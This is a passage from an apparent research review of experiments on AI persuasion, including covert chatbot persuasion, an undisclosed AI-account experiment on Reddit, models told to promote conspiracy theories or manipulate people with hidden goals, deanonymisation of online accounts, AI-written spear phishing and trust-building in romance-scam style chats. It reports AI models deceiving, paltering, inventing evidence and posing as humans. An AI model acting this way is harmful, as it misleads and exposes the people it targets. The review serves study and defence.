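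Other experiments found much smaller gains from personalisation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three methods, all of which used people's initial ratings and written reasons. Two also used nine personal and political details. The average gain was 0.4 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6), and no method gained as much as a full point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment, removing personalisation reduced the effect by 1.6 points, but the result was inconclusive because the confidence interval ran from a loss of 6.0 to a gain of 2.9.

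Chance could account for part of the disagreement. GPT-4 debated only 150 people with access to their personal data and 150 without it. Comparing the two groups directly gave a p-value of 0.04, meaning that if the data made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in 25 experiments. A result this close to the usual cutoff of 0.05 is compatible with a very small benefit, and small experiments that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate the true effect.

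The design may matter too. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' study, people discussed their own opinions over several exchanges, so a model with no personal data could soon learn what they thought and respond to it. Salvi and colleagues assigned each participant a side at random and told GPT-4 to write only a sentence or two at each of three stages. GPT-4 therefore had little chance to learn what the person really believed, and the personal data had more to add. The evidence on single messages counts against this explanation, which implies that personalisation should help most where there is little or no conversation. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which GPT-4 wrote messages using up to nine personal attributes. On average, these messages did no better than a well-written generic one. The survey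 also cites a study in which adverts fitted to people's personalities did slightly better.

The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues supplied more data and found a smaller gain. According to the survey, a persuader that used personal data perfectly could never do worse with the data than without it, because it could ignore the data. Results near zero therefore show that the methods researchers have tried add little, and a better method might add more.

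Personal data most likely make arguments about policy slightly more persuasive on average. A decisive experiment would use one model and one set of issues, vary the length of the conversation and the personal data independently, and let participants argue for what they believe. None of these studies tested whether personal data help someone choose whom to approach or pose convincingly as a friend, and the data could be much more useful for those purposes.

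### How long the change lasts

In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues reported that about a third of the effect on American voters remained after more than a month, but this figure is less reliable because it comes from a positive correlation between how much people's ratings changed during the experiment and how much they had changed at the follow-up. Someone who gave a careless first rating and two accurate later ones would show the same pattern as someone the model had lastingly persuaded. When the researchers compared the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups directly at the follow-up, about a quarter of the original gap in candidate preference remained, and this remaining gap could have been due to chance.

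The longest follow-up is by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. An operator who wanted votes would therefore do best to reach people shortly before election day, or repeatedly.

These follow-ups also help answer a common objection, that participants simply say what researchers seem to want to hear. A change still detectable months later is hard to explain that way, though the objection may account for some of the much larger effect straight after a conversation.

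### From ratings to actions

None of these studies observed how anyone voted. Lin and colleagues asked Americans whom they would choose if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after talking with the pro-Harris model than after talking with the pro-Trump one. The corresponding difference for Trump was 2.2 points.

Two studies measured real actions. In one, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a model tried to get people to sign one of eight real British petitions, and the conversations had a sizable effect on signing. But the effects on attitudes did not necessarily match the effects on actions, and conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act. A campaign that changes what people say about an issue may therefore do little to make them act on it.

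In the other study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Because so little money was at stake, the result is better evidence that AI can prompt small actions than that it can change ones that require a large sacrifice.

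### A persuasive chatbot in everyday use

In all these experiments, participants were certain to have a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that certainty. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot in one group to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

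Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 points for one open conversation. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted 21 percent of votes and the covert persuasion about 1 percent, though the 1 percent estimate is too imprecise to rule out no shift at all.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The researchers had chosen basic income because it connects with work, money and AI, and they added features to encourage conversations about these topics when too few occurred. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw a mention. This can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect was still only 0.09 points among people who received at least one argument for the chatbot's side. People whose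 habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a deliberate discussion of the issue.

People in the covert persuasion group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. This could limit its influence further, because *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that chatbots persuade less when people perceive them as politically biased.

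Velez and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately kept their instruction restrained and didn't train the model to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. On the other hand, the issue was an easy one, and views on a heated subject would probably have moved even less. The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change many minds by adjusting its assistant's instructions. It is less informative about fake accounts on social media, whose operators can raise a subject themselves and abandon an account once people distrust it.

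### The undisclosed test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the nearest thing to a field test of such accounts, without their subjects' knowledge. They used AI to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted 1,783 comments over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The accounts posed as ordinary people. According to Vice's *AI chatbots secretly ran a mind control experiment on Reddit*, one claimed to be a male rape victim and another a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. A separate program scanned users' profiles so the replies could appeal to them personally.

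On this forum, users can award a mark called a delta to commenters who change their view. The Decoder reported that the AI accounts received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. The researchers claimed that the AI's comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, a figure that PC Gamer included in the headline of *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*.

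The test drew wide condemnation after the researchers told the forum's moderators about it in 2025. Nobody had consented to take part, and the forum doesn't allow undisclosed AI content. Reddit's chief lawyer called it an "improper and highly unethical experiment", and the university said it was investigating and that the results would not be published (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argued that the harm went beyond the people who had received replies. She asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't (Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

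The claim of a three- to sixfold advantage deserves little weight. Ordinary commenters vary greatly in effort, and many are not trying to win a delta. Comparing the AI with them can't show how much of its advantage came from the quality of its arguments, its persistence, or the sympathy that an invented trauma might attract. The people who awarded the deltas had also asked for counterarguments, unlike most targets of an influence operation. A delta is a public gesture, and it doesn't show whether the person still held the new view a week later.

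The test is more informative about detection. Dozens of AI accounts took part in an active community under false identities for months, and the scandal began only when the researchers disclosed what they had done. This supports one premise of the argument about malicious swarms, that AI agents can join a real community without being exposed, but the evidence covers only a few dozen accounts on one forum.

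## Experiments in which the AI was told to mislead

In most experiments on political persuasion, the researchers wanted the AI to win an argument, and its falsehoods were a side effect. Other researchers have instructed models to argue for conspiracy theories, pursue a hidden goal or use manipulative techniques. The models often complied without a jailbreak. In the main experiments on conspiracy theories, models that argued for the theories raised belief in them about as much as models that argued against them lowered it.

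### Conspiracy theories and undecided people

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, gave their reasons for believing and doubting it, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 went on to a text conversation with a model, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In the first three experiments, a typical conversation lasted five to six minutes. A model with web search later rated 91 percent of the theories false and 2 percent true.

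The researchers chose undecided people because believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, which would have confused the comparison. The results therefore don't show whether an AI could convert a firm sceptic or make a believer more committed.

In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked with a jailbreak-tuned version of GPT-4o that had permission to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory (95 percent confidence interval 12.2 to 15.1) and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it (10.1 to 14.1). The difference between these averages could be due to chance. Arguing against the theory moved 16 percent of people by at least 40 points, while the misleading conversations in favour of it moved only 7 percent that far and more often produced small shifts.

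None of the experiments included a group that had a neutral conversation. Costello and colleagues relied on earlier studies in which such groups barely changed their beliefs. One was the team's own 2024 paper in *Science*, for which the journal has since issued an expression of concern. According to Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026), the team found the data errors themselves and say that the main conclusion held when they recalculated it. Because people were randomly assigned, the 25.7-point gap between the two sides should still reflect the conversations. Only the split between upward and downward effects is uncertain. If everyone's rating would have risen by 2 points anyway, the true effects would be 11.6 points upwards and 14.1 downwards.

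The second experiment used standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, and 814 new participants. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the conspiracy theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. Compared with this, retraining the model to remove its safeguards added about 1.7 points to the misleading effect, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 3.9. When told to argue for the theory, the standard model did so in 97 percent of conversations, the same share as the retrained one, so its safeguards evidently did little to stop it promoting conspiracy theories.

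In both experiments, people rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and more informative than those of the model arguing against the theory, and they considered the two about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest that arguing for a theory someone finds partly credible affirms that person's judgement, while arguing against it challenges them. This advantage may not extend to other models, because the pooled ratings from all four experiments favoured the model arguing against the theory. Even so, people's impressions seem to offer weak protection. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a separate study in which more conversational chatbots won more trust even when they were badly wrong.

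Some people were much easier to persuade than others. Costello and colleagues estimated how far apart the two kinds of conversation would leave each person. The average gap was 17.5 points for the quarter who were hardest to persuade and 39.1 points for the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, while frequent users of AI were more resistant. Political views and age were not reliably linked to susceptibility.

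### What an instruction to be accurate changed

In the third experiment, 818 people talked with standard GPT-4o. The researchers no longer let it invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It could still argue for the theory, but belief rose by only 4.6 points (2.5 to 6.6). Arguments against the theory worked about as well as before.

The researchers also had AI models split the conversations into separate claims and score the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. The table includes only checkable claims that supported the model's assigned side, and a claim counts as false if it scored below 40.

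| Version of GPT-4o | Belief when arguing for | False claims when arguing for | Belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuned | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model didn't follow instructions. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to, and often argued against the theory while presenting accurate information. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations, which implies a rise of about 7.8 points in the rest. By this arithmetic, weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the reduction and the model's failure to comply for the remainder.

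The remaining effect came mostly from accurate statements. A model can mention a real government cover-up without saying that nothing connects it to the theory under discussion, and let the reader draw the wrong conclusion. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points with the jailbreak-tuned model, 11.5 with the standard one and 5.1 with the one told to be accurate. A fact-checker who judged each claim separately would find little to flag in these conversations.

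The accuracy instruction worked, but the researchers had put it in the same standing instructions that told the model to promote the theory. Whoever deploys a model usually writes those instructions, so a propagandist could leave out the demand for accuracy or permit the model to invent evidence, as the researchers did in their other experiments. If the model is open-weight, no company can add the demand back. Costello and colleagues therefore describe the instruction as a proof of concept, not a robust defence against determined misuse. It could still be useful in a consumer chatbot, where the company writes the standing instructions and users can't edit them. To restrain the person who writes the instructions, a developer would have to build the rule into the model through training or enforce it with a separate check.

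### Four newer models

The fourth experiment suggests that a developer can do this. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four leading models of the time, all with their normal safeguards. The instructions again permitted the models to invent evidence. These are the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory:

| Model | Argued for the theory | Change in belief | False claims |
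|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of these conversations and declined in 15.6 percent. People who talked with it therefore believed the theory less afterwards, even though its instructions were to convince them. The experiment doesn't show which part of OpenAI's training or safeguards produced this behaviour. It used only one set of instructions, so it also doesn't show how GPT-5.2 would respond to a jailbreak or to someone who kept rewording the request.

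The three newer models had larger effects than GPT-4o, but they also wrote more, averaging about 2,580 words per conversation, roughly twice as many as standard GPT-4o. Claude changed beliefs more than Gemini did, even though the share of its claims that were false was less than half of Gemini's. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the earlier finding that fabrication adds little to persuasion.

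### What people would post

An influence operation gains more if the people it persuades pass the message on. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The researchers didn't let anyone publish a post, because they didn't want to spread conspiracy theories.

After conversations against the theory, the share of people who would probably post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. Conversations in favour of the theory had much less effect. The share who would post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, and each of these increases could be due to chance. With GPT-5.2, the share who would post in support fell by 20.8 points.

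When the model argued its assigned side, arguing against a theory changed posting about three times as much as arguing for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't rule out that writing about the theory a second time made people more cautious regardless of what the model said. If the difference is real, an operation's converts would spread its claims less than their private beliefs suggest. This would matter less to an operator who already posts from their own accounts.

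### How well a correction worked

The researchers debriefed everyone whom a model had been told to convince of a theory. These participants first read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They then had a second conversation with GPT-4o, which had the full record of the first conversation, including the hidden instructions, and rebutted the false claims in it.

In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level. In the fourth, people who had heard the case against their theory also received a correction, which didn't undo the effect of their first conversation.

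The correction was tested under close to ideal conditions. It came within minutes, from a model that had a record of what the first one had said, and participants had just learned that they had probably been deceived. The design can't separate the effect of that notice from the effect of the rebuttal. Most targets of a real operation would receive neither, and the only complete record of their conversation might belong to the operator. A correction can still address a theory when no one knows who has heard it. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that researchers at Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon have shown that chatbots can counter emerging conspiracy theories.

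Because Costello and colleagues corrected everyone, they also could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The closest evidence is from the experiments on political views, where most of the change faded within months, but belief in conspiracy theories may not fade in the same way.

### Hidden goals and manipulative techniques

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro under two sets of instructions. Both gave the model a hidden goal. One also told it to use specific manipulative techniques to achieve that goal, while the other told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The comparison group read slanted information cards.

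In the policy experiments, participants rated their support for a proposal. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements. Participants could then act on their choice with bonus money, by donating it to a campaign group, staking it on their investment plan or exchanging it for a trial of the supplement. The group, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards.

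The table shows the share of participants who took each step, calculated from the study's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially leaned against the side the model or cards favoured.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
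| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had a clear effect on how people used their money only in finance. The differences in donations and supplement trials were small enough to be due to chance. People were more willing to sign a petition on the policy, which cost them nothing. About 40 percent agreed to sign after talking with the model told to manipulate, compared with 34 percent after reading the cards.

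Akbulut and colleagues had another AI model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of responses when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when it wasn't. The instruction to manipulate did not make the model detectably better at changing people's minds about policy, but it raised the share who changed sides on health from 41 to 55 percent.

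Some techniques may backfire. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to fear mainly when someone is already resisting. The counts are also approximate, because the AI judge was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples but only 57 percent on difficult ones. A monitoring system that ranked conversations by their number of manipulative phrases could easily miss the conversations that influenced people most.

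The differences between topics depend partly on the comparison group. The health cards, written as reviews from other users, were more persuasive than the policy or finance cards, so the model had less room to improve on them. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other topics, perhaps because its safeguards made it stick closely to the supplied information.

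Results also varied by country, with Indian participants differing from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to take action even though their existing beliefs were less likely to grow stronger. Evidence from the United States or Britain, where most of this research takes place, may therefore be a poor guide to other countries. King (2026) also cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the work, that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

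### How often models try to persuade people of harmful things

Researchers can't ethically try to talk volunteers into violence. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, avoided this problem by replacing the human with a second AI model. Their test, the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, measures whether a model tries to persuade rather than whether it succeeds.

The test covers 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories, ranging from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and plainly harmful acts. The researchers instruct the model under test to persuade a simulated user who starts out strongly opposed to the statement. A third model, the judge, labels each message as a persuasion attempt or not, and a separate check identifies refusals. The main attempt rates count only the tested model's first message. The judge gives only a yes or no because its ratings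 of persuasive effort proved unreliable. It agreed with the majority view of three human raters 84 percent of the time overall and 77 percent on the plainly harmful statements.

Kowal and colleagues (2025) found that nearly every model they tested would argue for at least some conspiracy theories. The models differed more on harmful topics, which included violence, human trafficking, torture and the sexual abuse of children. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini almost always declined to argue for these, while Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the simulated user in around 30 percent of cases, and GPT-4o in 59 percent. Yet GPT-4o refused every time the simulated user asked for help with the same acts, so its safeguards worked far more reliably against requests to assist with a crime than against requests to persuade someone else to commit one.

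Removing those safeguards had a large effect here. Across five harmful subjects, standard GPT-4o made an attempt in 48 to 91 percent of cases, and a jailbreak-tuned version did so in 93 to 100 percent. The result differs from that of the conspiracy experiments because retraining can only remove refusals that the model would otherwise have made.

Later models gave very different results. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade on the harmful statements less than 10 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro complied almost every time, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied in 35 percent of cases. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was still 75 percent after the researchers removed the most insistent wording from their instructions. Its rate fell from about 90 percent to about 25 percent when they set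 it to reason at greater length before answering. A company's models can therefore become less safe from one release to the next, and a single setting can change the result greatly. King notes that Google DeepMind tests its safeguards on subjects such as terrorism and child safety separately from its manipulation study.

Conspiracy theories remained easier to promote. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for them only 15 to 20 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 resisted far more often in Costello and colleagues' experiment, but its being a newer model may not be the only reason, because the two studies used different theories and instructions. Inspect Evals' *APE* reran the test on three older models in March 2026 and reported that GPT-4.1 tried to promote conspiracy theories 100 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 79 percent and o4-mini 13 percent. In a course project, Begmuratov found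 that four open-weight models made such attempts 85 to 100 percent of the time. An operator refused by one model can therefore switch to another that will comply.

Testing with simulated users is cheap and safe, but it may distort the measured rate of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative techniques in 64.5 percent of responses to simulated users when the model was told to manipulate them, about twice the rate with real people. They thought the difference was probably because simulated participants behave differently in conversation.

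The test also provides little evidence about blackmail, because its five harmful subjects do not include extortion. The human experiments did not involve threats either, and the participants who risked money could lose only a few dollars.

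## Experiments on profiling, deceiving and winning the trust of individuals

Extorting or defrauding a particular person requires learning about them, getting them to respond and often winning their confidence. Researchers have tested AI on each of these tasks. Models can infer personal facts from ordinary posts and identify the people behind some anonymous accounts for a few dollars each. In a trial with 7,741 university staff, deceptive emails that AI tailored to the recipient drew more clicks than generic ones, but fewer than those an expert tailored by hand. In a much smaller study, people trusted an AI posing as a human more than they trusted a real human. None of these experiments included a blackmail demand, so they provide evidence about preparing for blackmail but only indirect evidence about whether it would succeed.

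### Inferring private facts from ordinary posts

People reveal more in casual writing than they intend. In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 inferred that a writer was in Melbourne from a comment about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, a manoeuvre common there.

"Beyond Memorization: Violating Privacy via Inference with Large Language Models" tested whether nine models could infer personal facts from 520 real Reddit profiles. The models had to infer up to eight facts about each person: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, and its first three guesses included the right answer about 95 percent of the time. The paper estimated that a model did the work at a hundredth of the cost of a human and 240 times faster.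 Models could still infer many of the facts after a commercial tool had removed personal information from the text.

The 85 percent figure measures how often a model agreed with the researchers, who labeled the Reddit profiles by reading them, sometimes with the help of a search engine. They didn't check the labels with the users, so if a model drew the same wrong conclusion as a researcher, its answer would count as correct. The researchers could also label only facts that the posts gave some clue to, so the figure doesn't mean that a model can discover 85 percent of what there is to know about a stranger. About a quarter of the 1,184 labels concerned the person's sex, which a random guess would often get right, while only 53 concerned income.

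Newer tests give similar figures. The system in *GraphProfiler* (2026) inferred attributes correctly 86.7 percent of the time on one benchmark and 84.6 percent on another. It also identifies the posts behind each guess, and removing them lowered its success much more than removing the same number at random. People might therefore be able to protect themselves by deleting a few revealing posts instead of their whole history.

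A chatbot can also obtain personal information by asking for it. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan and Such, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 502 people that compared ordinary chatbots with ones instructed to draw out personal details. The instructed chatbots obtained significantly more. The most effective approaches relied on the social side of conversation and also made users feel the least at risk.

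### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Age, occupation and home town are rarely useful for blackmail on their own, but a few such facts together can identify one person. That exposes people who have written about an affair or an addiction under a pseudonym, because the damaging material is already public and only their anonymity protects them.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI could identify the people behind online accounts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web access to identify each person. It named 226 people correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

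These people were easier to identify than most because they had never tried to hide. For ethical reasons, the team didn't test the method on Hacker News or Reddit users who were really anonymous. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of the 33 scientists the team tried to identify, the agent named nine correctly and two wrongly. The researchers had to judge the matches themselves and are unsure of the exact accuracy.

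In a larger experiment, the team tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They set the system to answer only when very confident, so that 99 percent of its answers were correct. It found 45.1 percent of the accounts, compared with 0.1 percent for an older statistical method. AI also makes the older kind of attack easier. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports that agents with only general instructions reproduced a well-known attack that re-identified people from their film ratings and had originally required purpose-built software.

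Success depends heavily on how much someone has written. When Lermen and colleagues tried to match people across Reddit's film forums, they found only 2.8 percent of them at the same 99 percent standard. At a looser 90 percent standard, they found 3.1 percent of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned at least ten.

### Why false matches matter

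In most of these tests, the right person was always somewhere among the candidates. A real attacker usually can't know that, and the difference has a large effect on how many answers are wrong. The share of answers that are correct is:

correct matches ÷ (correct matches + wrong matches for people who are among the candidates + wrong matches for people who aren't)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that when an account's owner is among the candidates, a system names the right person 50 percent of the time and the wrong person 5 percent of the time. When the owner isn't among them, it still names somebody 5 percent of the time. If an attacker tries 1,000 accounts and all their owners are candidates, the system gives 500 correct names and 50 wrong ones, so 91 percent of its answers are right. If only 100 of the owners are candidates, the same system gives 50 correct names and 50 wrong ones (5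 for owners who are candidates and 45 for owners who aren't), so half of its answers are wrong.

An attacker can reduce the errors by accepting only the most confident answers. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find about 9 percent of those matches with 90 percent of its answers correct. By the formula, the method could then give a false name to no more than about one in a million accounts without a match. They tested 5,000 such accounts, far too few to measure a rate that low, and they acknowledge that their estimates become unreliable when matches are this rare.

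A false match can harm someone who has no connection with the account. If a blackmailer attributes another person's confession to a teacher, the teacher may be unable to prove to an employer that someone else wrote it. The blackmailer has little reason to check the match, because a wrong guess costs a few dollars and results in an unanswered message. Errors that would make the method useless to a court or a careful journalist may therefore do little to deter a blackmailer.

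### Tailored deceptive emails

Spear phishing is phishing that targets a particular person, using what the sender knows about them. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* describes the experiment behind Fred Heiding and colleagues' estimates of its cost. The researchers emailed 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, who had signed up for a study of targeted marketing. The link was clicked by 12 percent of those who received ordinary scam emails, 54 percent of those who received emails by human experts, 54 percent of those who received emails that AI researched and wrote alone, and 56 percent of those who received AI emails that a person could correct. The AI's profile of the recipient was accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases and described the wrong person in 4 percent. A later journal version, *Evaluating Large Language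 Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same click rates.

The experiment was too small to establish that AI had caught up with human experts, though many people took it that way. With about 25 people in each group, the AI emails could have been nearly 30 percentage points better or worse than the human ones. The comparison also favoured the AI. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, offering research positions to students of any subject, while the AI wrote to each person individually. Participants had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which made them easy to find online.

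Fraudsters frequently target older people. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers in California, who knew they were in a study about emails. Each volunteer received one to three messages, and twelve (11 percent) clicked a link in at least one. With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be about 6 to 18 percent. Carrier Management (2025), which reprinted the Reuters report, adds that five of the nine emails drew clicks and that the researchers took no money or bank details.

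This test had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI made the emails more effective. It does show that some older people will click on AI-written scams even when they know someone is studying how they handle email. The 91 messages from Meta's AI drew 8 clicks and the 40 from DeepSeek drew none, but this is weak evidence of a difference between the models because the emails also differed in what they offered. One of the successful ones promised free coffee.

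The strongest evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), an experiment added to the regular security training of 7,741 staff at a German university. The study reports that AI personalisation raised the click rate from 3.9 percent for generic emails to 10.0 percent, or about 2.6 times. The researchers' institute, BIFOLD, puts the increase at 2.4 times in its summary, *AI Goes Phishing*.

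Both figures probably overstate the effect of personalisation. Most of the generic emails went to staff a web search had found nothing about, and these people clicked on generic emails less often than their colleagues. The researchers also sent generic emails to a random sample of the staff they had found online, which allows a fairer comparison. The table covers only staff with public information and counts only emails that arrived.

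| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Generic, written by AI | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by an expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

On these figures, the AI-personalised emails had a click rate about 1.5 times that of the generic AI email and 2.1 times that of the generic human one. Some of the difference may be due to subject matter, since one generic email was about a password and the other about a survey, while the personalised ones were mostly about conferences and collaborations.

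The expert, a senior security researcher, spent seven minutes on each person and did more than twice as well as the AI. The result doesn't show how a leading model would compare, because Czybik and colleagues deliberately ran small open-weight models on their own computers. But the AI emails cost about 3 cents each, and a criminal who can send thousands of them may not mind a lower success rate.

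More information about the recipient did not make the AI more effective. Staff with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3 percent of the personalised emails, about half the rate of other staff. They clicked on 5 to 6 percent of generic emails, so personalisation made almost no difference for them. Czybik and colleagues found that the models made less direct use of the facts in long profiles, which left the emails vaguer. A better model might avoid this.

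The university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the rates. It had also let the emails bypass its spam filter, though in a separate test the filter flagged only one in 3,949. Staff could not opt out, so the researchers recorded clicks anonymously and read every email before sending it.

A click shows that someone found a message plausible or interesting enough to open the link, but not that they would have typed in a password or sent money, or how they would have responded to a threat. Some people click out of curiosity about a message they already distrust. In the survey that followed the German trial, which only 19 people completed, those who had received AI-personalised emails reported feeling little pressure to click. The emails seem to have worked by appealing to people's interests, though the sample is too small to be sure.

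### A week of conversation with a stranger

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer spends weeks or months winning a victim's trust as a friend or partner, then steers them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether AI could win that trust. For seven days, 22 participants each texted two conversation partners, believing that both were people. One was a trained member of university staff and the other was an AI. Both followed the same broad plan, based on real scams, but kept the conversations platonic.

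At the end of the week, participants rated the AI higher on a combined measure of trust, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Its advantage was clearest for emotional trust, while the difference in reliability was small enough to be due to chance. Participants had sent the AI 70 to 80 percent of all their messages.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 participants installed the AI's suggestion, and four installed the human's. This result is weaker than the one on trust. If nobody installed both apps, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 18 percent of the time. If everyone who installed the human's suggestion also installed the AI's, it would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. The apps also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, which some people may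 have found more useful.

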